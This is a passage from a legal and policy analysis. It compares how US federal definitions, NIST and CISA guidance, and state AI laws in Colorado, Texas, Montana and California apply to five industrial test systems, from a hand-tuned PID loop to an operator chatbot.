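- a system that performs tasks in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves when it gets data
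- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks and cognitive architectures (computer models of how the mind works)
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals

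The list combines the "human" and "ideal" types of definition that Krafft and colleagues distinguished. The third item oddly lists neural networks as examples of systems designed to be like people. The learned controller at ENEOS would qualify on that ground, even though it turns temperatures into valve settings and doesn't think like a person.

Congress wrote this definition only for the Pentagon's AI research and development. It also told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition within a year. In November 2019, three months after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* reported that the US government still had no official definition of AI.

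The second definition comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and coordinates federal AI research. It appears in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024). It defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This wording is almost identical to the OECD's from 2019. Under the definition's second sentence, AI systems perceive their environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options for information or action.

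By the time the Mercatus Center published *What Is AI?*, Congress had put two definitions of AI into law, and they differ a good deal. The paper notes that hundreds of definitions exist and credits Congress with simplifying the choice by enacting only one.

The third definition is from *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing the risks of AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It describes an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can generate outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a given set of objectives, and adds that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The definition no longer requires humans to have defined the objectives, and the words "such as" allow for other outputs, including generated text.

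Those two changes would suit a chatbot, but NIST had finished most of the work on the framework before ChatGPT's release. It asked for comments on drafts in March and August 2022, according to a copy of its web page, and published the framework eight weeks after the release. The Council of the EU had also removed "human-defined" from its draft before ChatGPT came out.

### The five test systems under the federal definitions

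| System | Defence act (signed 2018) | Initiative Act (in force 2021) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | Arguable | Yes under the first sentence, no under the second | Yes |
| Predictive controller, model fitted to data | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Learned controller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person-detection stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator chatbot | Yes | Yes, though the wording fits awkwardly | Yes |

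There is a surprisingly good case that the PID loop is AI under the defence act. An engineer installs it because the weather and the incoming steam vary unpredictably, and nobody supervises its individual adjustments.

Federal agencies nevertheless don't have to treat a hand-tuned PID loop in a building's boiler room as AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget adopted the defence act's definition for its rules on the government's use of AI. The rules excluded systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that humans defined, much as Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act does. However, the Office also told agencies not to regard any system as too simple to count, which rules out a complexity threshold like the one CEPS later suggested to the European Commission. The memorandum that replaced these rules in April 2025 kept both points. A predictive controller whose model comes from regression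 is therefore probably AI under both sets of rules.

Under the Initiative Act, the PID loop's status depends on whether the definition's second sentence is a condition or only a description. The loop reads a sensor, but it doesn't build a model of anything. If a court treated the sentence as a condition, the loop would not be AI, and neither would a predictive controller that uses a model engineers wrote from physical equations.

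By contrast, a predictive controller fitted to test data, such as one in an oil refinery, matches the second sentence better than any of the other systems do, because it uses a model that software derived from measurements. The definition, which US presidents have preferred since 2023, fits a chatbot like ChatGPT less well, because "perceive" is a strange word for reading a prompt and, as the OECD has since acknowledged, nobody directly programs a language model's objectives.

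### Who has to follow the definitions

The Initiative Act's definition applies only to a chapter of the US Code that deals with federal research and imposes no duties on the makers of AI products. The definition's breadth can help industry, since a narrower one might exclude plant controllers from federal research programmes. Manufacturers therefore have much less reason to oppose it than they had to oppose the European Commission's 2021 draft.

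NIST's framework doesn't bind anyone by itself either. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* slides call it a "voluntary resource". A company can ignore it, or apply it to the person-detection stop but not the PID loops, unless a law, a regulator or a contract refers to the framework, as some state laws do.

Suppose a refinery's purchasing department requires its supplier to follow the framework for "all AI systems", using NIST's definition. If the supplier's equipment contains 2,000 PID loops and each takes an hour to document, the clause adds about a year of work for one employee without making the loops any safer. The supplier could avoid this by asking for a clause limited to machine learning. But someone has to notice the problem before the contract is signed, and the people who write purchasing terms are rarely control engineers.

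### NIST's four functions and the learned controller

NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ENEOS engineers ran the 35-day trial of their controller a year before NIST published the framework, but their work illustrates most of it.

The Govern function covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. NIST puts much of the responsibility on senior leaders, who influence how everyone else treats risk, and expects this work to continue alongside the other three functions. A plant with a learned controller would decide who may switch it on, who approves retraining and who answers for a bad decision.

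In the map function, the organisation describes the system's purpose, setting and limits. The controller's purpose is to keep a liquid level steady and save steam. Its setting includes flammable butadiene, and its limits depend on the conditions the simulator covered. If the plant changes its feedstock, the engineers should be able to tell from this description whether the controller was trained on anything similar.

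Measure means testing the system and tracking how it performs. NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Suppose that small overshoots each waste $200 of steam and happen 50 times a year, and that a disastrous valve setting, combined with a failed interlock, would do $200 million of damage once in 10,000 years. Multiplying frequency by cost gives

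overshoots: 50 × $200 = $10,000 a year

disaster: (1/10,000) × $200,000,000 = $20,000 a year

The disaster is the larger risk, but a 35-day trial would almost certainly not reveal it. The trial would include about five overshoots, enough to estimate roughly how often they happen. To assess the risk of disaster, engineers need simulated emergencies, an analysis of the interlocks, and evidence that the controller fails safely outside the conditions it was designed for.

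In the manage function, the organisation decides whether to use the system, which risks to deal with first, and how to respond when something goes wrong. The rule-based limits at ENEOS and the switch back to conventional control are part of this function.

The framework fits this controller quite well, mainly because it leaves so much to the organisation. NIST also wants AI to protect privacy and avoid harmful bias against people, but a plant's operator can note that a distillation column raises neither issue and skip both. However, NIST doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a careless company could complete all four functions on paper and still tolerate a dangerous controller.

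### Profiles for particular uses

A framework that covers both a valve controller and a chatbot can't go into much detail about either. NIST therefore keeps the framework broad and writes "profiles" that adapt it to a technology, a sector or a type of risk. It has drafted one on cybersecurity. Other agencies can write profiles too, and the State Department has written one on human rights, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

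NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks and about 200 actions for dealing with them. One risk is "confabulation", NIST's word for false statements that a model presents confidently. For example, an operator chatbot might give the right procedure with the wrong valve number. Other risks, such as obscene images and breaches of copyright, have little to do with running a plant.

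NIST seems to have published only a plan for a critical infrastructure profile so far. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April 2026, announced the start of work on the profile. The generative AI profile had appeared more than twenty months earlier, so chatbots got tailored guidance from NIST first. No finished critical infrastructure profile seems to have followed by early December.

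President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave NIST 270 days to write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST published the profile on the 270th day. The order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and Biden probably would not have set that deadline if hundreds of millions of people had not just started using chatbots.

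This is good evidence that chatbots influenced the order in which guidance appeared, but weaker evidence that industry lost out. Biden's order also dealt with infrastructure, and in April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure operators based on NIST's four functions. Makers of plant equipment already had functional-safety standards, while makers of text generators had almost nothing comparable, so a sensible agency with limited staff might have started with generative AI even without political pressure.

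The concept note is clearly about industrial equipment. Sheh and Stanley list infrastructure's special needs, including deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", meaning that a damaged system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One of their examples is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully while alerting its human supervisors, which would suit both the predictive controller and the learned one. Another is a robot with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which is close to the person-detection stop. They also mention diagnostic assistants that give traceable reasons for their recommendations, a demanding standard for an operator chatbot.

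The emphasis on determinism deserves some caution, because determinism makes failures easier to reproduce and investigate but no less likely. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. That distinguishes most controllers from chatbots, whose makers usually build in some randomness. But a neural network that stays fixed after training can also be deterministic and still miss a crouching worker, and it will miss her whenever it receives the same image.

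Sheh and Stanley also want to harmonise definitions across AI and infrastructure, and they ask readers to report "sources of confusion, contradiction, and ambiguity". A control engineer could start by asking whether a PID loop is AI. Their note links to the Initiative Act's definition but builds on a framework that has its own, and a PID loop may be AI under one definition but not the other.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

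On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries published more specific advice for infrastructure operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as water treatment or power generation.

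The introduction opens with the release of ChatGPT, but the definition that follows comes from the older tradition. CISA uses much of the Initiative Act's wording but leaves out the reference to objectives, which makes its definition even broader than NIST's.

CISA classes ladder logic, a traditional way of programming industrial controllers with rules such as "if the tank is full, stop the pump", as AI that doesn't use machine learning. It puts some safety instrumented systems, the automatic trips that shut down a process in an emergency, in the same group. The interlocks that protected the column at ENEOS from its AI controller could therefore be AI themselves. Applied strictly, the definition makes some of CISA's advice puzzling. For example, CISA recommends that AI systems be able to revert to "traditional automation", much of which is also AI under its definition.

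The confusion does little harm because CISA then distinguishes traditional statistics and rule-based programs from machine learning, large language models and AI agents (software that takes actions on its own). The guidance concentrates on the last three, since connecting them to a plant raises more complicated safety and security problems. Operators may also apply it to older methods.

This approach is most useful for classifying the predictive controller. CISA lists regression under traditional statistical modelling, and mentions forecasting and optimisation as common uses. A controller with a regression model therefore counts as AI but falls outside the main focus of the guidance, whereas the European Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether it is AI at all. If the model contains a neural network, the controller falls within the main focus. A control engineer could work out which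 case applies in a few minutes.

CISA also separates the techniques by where they belong in a plant. It uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Machine learning typically operates at levels 0 to 3, where it might spot a failing pump or help a local controller stay in a safe state. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. An operator chatbot in the control room would be at a lower level than CISA considers typical for a language model.

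CISA says that because language models can make things up, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It doesn't say the same of machine learning in general, though it warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. The distinction is reasonable, but it is no reason to trust the person-detection stop, because its network can also be wrong without giving any sign of it.

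For systems that control equipment directly, CISA wants operators to limit what AI can do without a human in the loop. The six months when ENEOS staff typed in recommendations by hand fit this advice better than the later operation without manual takeovers. A safety stop that reacts in milliseconds can't wait for human approval. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA allows for other protections, such as safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors, which can trigger human intervention when something looks wrong.

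In a few places, the guidance presents chatbot risks as risks of AI in general. Its general table of risks includes hallucination and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Neither is very relevant to a controller that reads only temperatures and pressures, although an attacker could still feed it false sensor values. The table also includes risks that do apply to industrial systems, such as a model becoming less accurate as the plant changes. Engineers can skip the irrelevant risks because the guidance is advisory. If legislators copied the table into a statute, the maker of a valve controller might have to document its defences against prompt injection.

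CISA writes that current international standards for AI mostly suit office and data-centre computing and lack a focus on operational technology. This supports the complaint that rule-makers neglect factories, but it doesn't show that chatbots are the reason, since engineers had treated the two kinds of computing as separate fields for decades.

### From artificial intelligence to "super intelligence"

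Biden's 2023 order adopted the Initiative Act's definition. Trump revoked that order, but his subsequent January 2025 order on AI policy, which the U.S. Code reprints in its notes, kept the same definition.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump had polled his social media followers on two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 responses.

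The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term, "super intelligence", covers whatever the Initiative Act defines as AI, and that the order doesn't change which technologies federal law covers. On a literal reading of that Act's first sentence, the term therefore includes the device that holds a tank at 80 degrees. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* had adopted the new term by the next day, and still lists manufacturing among its priorities.

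The vote is a rare case in which the public's impression of AI directly influenced official terminology. It had no effect on the definition, but that could change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the Initiative Act. Someone asked to define "super intelligence" will probably think first of the most capable models. A definition limited to those models would exclude the PID loop, but it could also exclude learned controllers and person detectors from research and standards programmes that rely on the current wording. Wiley also warns that federal terminology could diverge from state laws and international standards, which still refer to AI.

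## State laws in Colorado, Texas, Montana and California

Without a general federal law on AI, several states have written their own. Colorado, Texas and Montana started from nearly identical definitions of an AI system, yet only Montana's law has a provision aimed at industrial plants. California also has a broad definition, but two of its best-known AI laws cover companion chatbots and the most powerful models.

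Colorado and Texas define AI as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition closely follows the OECD's revision of November 2023, but neither state copied the EU's Recital 12, which excludes software that only follows human-written rules. The statutes would give a judge little help in deciding whether a PID loop is AI. The loop's maker could argue that a fixed formula infers nothing, and an opponent could answer that "any machine-based system" is meant to be broad.

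### Colorado's 2024 act and its exemptions

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in May 2024. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the bill's drafters modeled it on the EU's risk-graded framework but used a narrower conception of risk. An AI system was high-risk only if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision had to affect whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

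Companies that made or used high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used these systems also had to run a risk-management programme that took account of NIST's framework or a similar one, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and let people appeal against adverse decisions. Companies also had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, even one that played no part in consequential decisions, unless this was obvious.

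None of this would have affected a learned controller on a distillation column. The controller fitted the definition, but it operates equipment such as steam valves and doesn't make decisions like whether someone gets a loan.

The act also listed eighteen exempt technologies, from calculators and spell-checkers to firewalls and AI-enabled video games, but the list exempted nothing that would otherwise have been high-risk. A system was high-risk only if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and every exemption lapsed if the technology did either. The last entry covered technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations and answer questions, as long as a use policy banned discriminatory or harmful content. A chatbot that helped a bank reject borrowers was therefore high-risk even with such a policy, and one that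 suggested recipes didn't need the exemption.

Everything on the list is office, internet or consumer software. The drafters presumably wanted to reassure people who wondered whether the definition covered their spreadsheets. The high-risk category already left out thermostats and process controllers, so the drafters had little reason to worry about factories. If they had been worried, they would probably have added these devices to the list.

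Industry's objections were also about decisions on people. In December 2024 the software trade group BSA (2024) sent Colorado a marked-up copy of the act whose definition of a high-risk system referred to an intended purpose of making a consequential decision "about a consumer". That change would have helped makers of general-purpose software that a customer decides to use for hiring, but it would not have affected makers of valve controllers.

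### Colorado's 2026 replacement

The main duties in Colorado's 2024 act were due to start in February 2026. The state postponed them to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and replaced the act before that date. Polis had signed the 2024 act "with reservations" about its complexity, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), and he convened the working group whose framework led to the new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). He signed it on 14 May 2026.

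The new act applies to "automated decision-making technology" and no longer depends on the definition of an AI system. The term means technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. A company has duties only if the technology materially influences a consequential decision. The areas these decisions cover are much the same as before, but no longer include legal services.

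This solves the problem of the PID loop, because the loop processes temperatures rather than personal data, and nobody needs to ask whether it infers anything. The new definition is also broader than the old one because it doesn't require inference or machine learning. It covers a lender's logistic regression or a points formula from the 1980s if it affects who gets a loan. This satisfies Schuett's wish to drop the word AI from such laws and addresses O'Shaughnessy's concern about harmful old-fashioned algorithms, at least for decisions about people.

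The duties are lighter than in 2024, because the law no longer requires a risk-management programme or annual impact assessments. The maker has to give its customers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. The company that uses the technology has to notify people beforehand. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. It must also tell that person how to correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

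The person-detection stop shows how much these duties depend on use. Halting a robot arm isn't a decision about anybody's employment. But suppose the system also records which workers keep stepping too close to the arm, and the employer uses those records to decide whom to dismiss. The same camera and neural network would then materially influence a consequential decision, and the employer would have to tell the workers about it. This distinction is sensible because the workers' interest in an explanation comes from the dismissal, not from the arm stopping.

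Conversational tools now have an exemption that has some effect. It applies if nobody markets, configures or intends the tool for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids such use. A recruiter who asks a general chatbot to rank applicants can't rely on the exemption, because she intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision. The chatbot's supplier has to provide documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or sold the chatbot for.

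The exemption for spreadsheets shows the influence of chatbots more clearly. The 2024 list simply included "spreadsheets". Under the 2026 version, a spreadsheet loses the exemption if it uses machine learning, a foundation model or a large language model, or if it doesn't need a person to analyse it. The legislature was evidently responding to the use of chatbot makers' technology in office software. The change affects human-resources departments far more than refineries.

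The new duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reports that a court order suspends enforcement of both the old act and the new one. The order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI doesn't have to file until the state finishes writing its rules. Companies may therefore have duties in January that the state can't yet enforce.

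### Texas: a broad definition and bans that depend on intent

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, has the same broad definition of AI as Colorado's 2024 act. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, and courts are supposed to interpret it broadly to promote its purposes. A refinery with a learned controller is therefore a "deployer", and a refinery with only PID loops is arguably one too.

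This has little practical effect, because most of the act bans deliberate wrongdoing. It prohibits developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bans government social scoring, some government uses of biometric data, and AI whose sole purpose is to infringe constitutional rights.

Colorado and Texas treat unintentional discrimination differently. Suppose an employer's hiring software rejects twice as many women as equally qualified men, although nobody intended this. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the employer would have had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent the disparity. In Texas, the employer violates the AI act only if it intended to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The Texas penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000,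 but the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing.

A PID loop can't encourage anyone to commit a crime. Criminal law would already cover an engineer who deliberately programmed a controller to burst a vessel, and the AI act would add little. The act's disclosure rule doesn't affect plants either, since it binds only government agencies and health-care providers. The rule wouldn't require even a city waterworks to label a chatbot it gave its operators, because the act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in the course of their employment.

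One possible benefit of the act for industry is a programme in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences. The maker of a learned controller could apply, which would be harder if the act's definition of AI covered only chatbots and image recognition.

An earlier version of the bill came close to that. The committee text of 10 April 2025, the Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025), defined AI as machine learning and related technology that trains statistical models to perform "tasks normally associated with human intelligence or perception". Its examples were computer vision, speech or language processing, and content generation. The definition combines a technique with a comparison to human abilities, and its examples resemble the AI products then in the news.

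It would have suited manufacturers better than the final wording does. It would have excluded the PID loop and most predictive controllers, since few people associate minimising a quadratic cost function with human intelligence. The learned controller's status would have been open to argument, because it took over a job that operators did by judgement. Only the person-detection stop and the operator chatbot would clearly have been AI.

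Between April and the final vote, Texas legislators replaced this narrow definition with the broad one. There seems to be no published explanation. Most likely they were imitating Colorado and Montana, which had already enacted almost the same wording, since a shared definition is convenient for companies that operate in several states. The change fits poorly with the theory that chatbots made legal definitions too broad. The narrow definition was the one that most resembled the public's picture of AI, and the law came to cover industrial controllers when Texas dropped it.

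The drafts also show legislators responding to chatbots directly, as one would expect under public pressure. The April text banned AI made solely to produce child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes, but it had no rule about conversations. By 20 May, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill also banned intentionally developing a system "capable of" sexual text conversations while imitating a child. The final act covers a system that "engages in" them. This wording is more favorable to makers of general-purpose chatbots, since almost any language model might be capable of such conversations.

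The act also lets a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or any other nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risks. The NIST profile has little to offer the maker of a valve controller, but the maker can follow another framework instead.

The stated reasons for the bill mostly concern software that judges people and do not mention industrial equipment. These concerns predate ChatGPT. The Senate Research Center summarises testimony about AI that compromises privacy, perpetuates bias or makes wrong decisions that hurt consumers. Supporters mentioned racial profiling and opaque government decisions, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights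 group EFF-Austin, praised the bill for focusing on "real harms" rather than a Terminator scenario.

### Montana's rule for AI in critical infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), mainly protects people from regulation. It lets state and local governments restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

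One section does require the operator to develop a risk-management policy if a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part. The list of facilities, in Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025), comes from a law against trespassing. It includes refineries, power stations, waterworks, dams, pipelines and any "chemical, polymer, or rubber manufacturing facility". A synthetic-rubber plant like the one at ENEOS would therefore qualify in Montana, whereas the EU's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include chemical production. Montana's list also includes prisons and cable-television lines because it was written for the trespass law.

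Montana made one important change to Colorado's definition of an AI system, replacing "machine-based" with "machine learning-based". That excludes a PID loop tuned by hand and a predictive controller whose model comes from physical equations. If a vendor fitted the model by regression, the controller's status depends on whether regression counts as machine learning, which the act doesn't settle. The learned controller and the person-detection stop are clearly AI systems.

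It is much harder to tell whether the controllers are *critical* AI systems. The act uses this term for a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but doesn't define that phrase. The phrase and most of the surrounding text closely match Colorado's 2024 act, where "consequential decision" meant decisions about loans, jobs and the like. If a Montana court adopted Colorado's meaning, no controller would be critical, and the section about AI in power stations would apply to almost no power stations.

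Courts usually avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. A judge would therefore have good reason to use the ordinary meaning of "consequential decision" instead. Opening a dam's floodgates certainly fits that meaning. A small correction to a steam valve might not, although thousands of these corrections together determine whether the plant is safe.

The exemptions cause more trouble. Montana adopted Colorado's exemption for a system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task". In a law about hiring and lending, that phrase suggests tasks like sorting application forms. But the maker of almost any industrial AI used in a refinery could argue that its product fits the description. The ENEOS controller, for example, performed only one task. A court that accepted this argument would exempt most of the systems the section was presumably written to cover.

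Montana's act exempts technology that communicates in natural language to give information, make recommendations or answer questions, if a use policy prohibits generating unlawful content. In Colorado this exemption stopped applying when the chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but Montana left out that condition. The operator of a dam could follow a chatbot's advice on when to open the gates, and the chatbot would not be critical AI as long as its supplier had an ordinary use policy. Even without the exemption, a chatbot that only gives advice might not be critical AI, because it might not "control" the dam.

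So the act treats the least predictable of the five test systems more leniently than the others, probably because its drafters copied text carelessly rather than because of a considered judgement that chatbots are safe.

### How Montana's shutdown requirement disappeared

The bill's first version was much more useful for a plant. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) applied to any AI system that controlled critical infrastructure. The operator had to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator also had to maintain, test and review every year a fallback mechanism that would keep the facility running without the AI.

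ENEOS would have met most of this already, because its operators could return to conventional control at any time. The rule would have needed some interpretation for faster equipment, where a human can't take over and the safe fallback is a simpler automatic controller or a full stop. But process engineers recognise its requirements as good practice.

Montana's wording seems to have come from a California bill about very different AI. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to take into account, "as appropriate", that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Montana's bill used both phrases in a nearly identical sentence, although it did not define "full shutdown". If the sentence came from SB 1047, a debate about the models behind chatbots led to a fairly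 good rule for industrial controllers in Montana.

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), requested a committee amendment that removed the shutdown and fallback duties and left only the risk-management policy. The amendment also added the category of critical AI, with its exemptions. No public testimony seems to show who wanted the change.

The remaining duty is slight, because the operator has to develop the policy only "after deploying the system", with no deadline. The policy must be reasonable, and in developing it the operator must consider NIST's framework, another recognised framework, or the "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI. This is presumably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, which Colorado cited, since ISO 4200 is a table of dimensions for steel tubes. The codified version, Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled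 by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), still contains the error. A plan that the operator has prepared under federal requirements is also enough, and the act sets no penalty for having no policy.

The State Policy Network supports right-to-compute laws, and its *Right to Compute Explained* praises Montana for combining a broad principle of liberty with "targeted safeguards for high consequence uses". That would have been a fair description of the bill as introduced, but the enacted version only requires a document.

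Other states have considered similar laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, which a House committee has approved, would require risk-management policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. New Hampshire legislators sent their bill for further study in 2026 instead of passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a similar one. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* lists infrastructure risk policies among the interests that can justify regulation, but it seems to leave out the section that requires operators to write one. A state that copied the model closely would keep the protection from regulation but impose no duty on operators.

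### California and the companion chatbot

California adopted a general definition of AI in 2024, in Assembly Bill 2885. The bill defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This wording is again close to the OECD's, and it is still arguable whether it covers a PID loop. The bill put the same definition into several California statutes to make them consistent. The definition imposes no duties by itself.

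California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the state's broad definition of AI but applies only to companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, business operations, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes many video-game characters and simple voice assistants. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot for control-room operators, even though it may run on the same language model as a companion product.

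The duties make sense only for a system that converses with people. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must say that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. When it knows a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't a person. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

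The law responds to a publicised harm. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited the death of a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. Because the law defines the product so specifically, it creates no compliance work for makers of distillation columns.

Some rules of this kind predate ChatGPT. In 2018 California passed a law against using undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way. The newer rules are more detailed and more numerous. In early 2024 Utah enacted a law on generative AI in commercial communications, which Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* contrasts with Colorado's more general approach. New York has had rules for AI companions since November 2025.

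California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, takes a third approach and regulates models by the computation used to train them. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The learned controller is far below California's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two similar laws as enacted, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027.

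### The five test systems in four states

The table shows the position under the laws described above, including Colorado's 2026 act in place of the one it replaced.

| System | Colorado | Texas | Montana | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop, tuned by hand | Not covered, no personal data | Arguably AI, no practical duties | Not AI | Arguably AI, no duties |
| Predictive controller, model fitted by regression | Not covered, no personal data | Probably AI, no practical duties | Depends on whether regression is machine learning | Probably AI, no duties |
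| Learned controller | Not covered, no personal data | AI, no practical duties | AI, with a risk policy if its decisions are "consequential" | AI, no duties |
| Person-detection stop | Covered only if the employer uses it for decisions about workers | AI, no practical duties | AI, with the same doubt about "consequential" | AI, no duties |
| Operator chatbot | Covered only if the employer uses it for decisions about workers | AI, bans on deliberate harm | Exempt if it has a use policy | AI, but not a companion chatbot |

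A company with plants in all four states has little to do under these laws for its controllers today. The broad definitions in Texas and California could still matter later, because legislators can attach new duties to them with a single cross-reference. The act that created the Texas definition also inserted it into the state's laws on biometric identifiers and consumer data. Neither concerns factories, but a future bill on the safety of AI in pipelines could borrow the definition in the same way, and legislators would then have to decide whether the bill should cover every PID loop in the state.

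## Whether duties should follow use, technique or capability

The table compares the five test systems under the EU rules, the US federal definitions and the general definitions of AI in Texas, Montana and California. It assumes that an engineer tuned the PID loop by hand and that the predictive controller's plant model comes from regression. The federal definitions don't by themselves create duties for makers, so the last column covers only state law, including Colorado's.

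| System | AI in the EU? | Real duties in the EU? | AI under federal definitions? | AI under state definitions? | Real duties in the states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | No | None | Yes under NIST's, arguable under others | Arguable in Texas and California, no in Montana | None |
| Predictive controller | Unclear | Only if it counts as AI and is high-risk | Yes, or probably | Probably in Texas and California, unclear in Montana | At most a risk policy in Montana |
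| Learned controller | Yes | Only if high-risk | Yes | Yes | At most a risk policy in Montana |
| Person-detection stop | Yes | Yes, mainly through machinery law | Yes | Yes | In Colorado, if an employer uses it to judge workers; perhaps a risk policy in Montana |
| Operator chatbot | Yes | Few, but more for the supplier of its language model | Yes | Yes | In Colorado, if an employer uses it to judge workers |

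A maker who knows only that its system counts as AI still knows little about its duties. The learned controller is AI in every jurisdiction with a general definition, but the maker of a version that only saves steam and can't hurt anyone has almost no duties. The maker of the person-detection stop has far more because of how the system is used.

### The argument for tiering by application

Suppose two boilers have automatic pressure shutdowns. One shutdown follows an engineer's rule that cuts the heat above 12 bar. The other uses a neural network that reads ten sensors and cuts the heat when it predicts a dangerous rise. If either shutdown fails, the boiler can burst, and people nearby deserve the same protection in both cases. This is the main argument for tiering by application, which means setting duties by what a system is used for.

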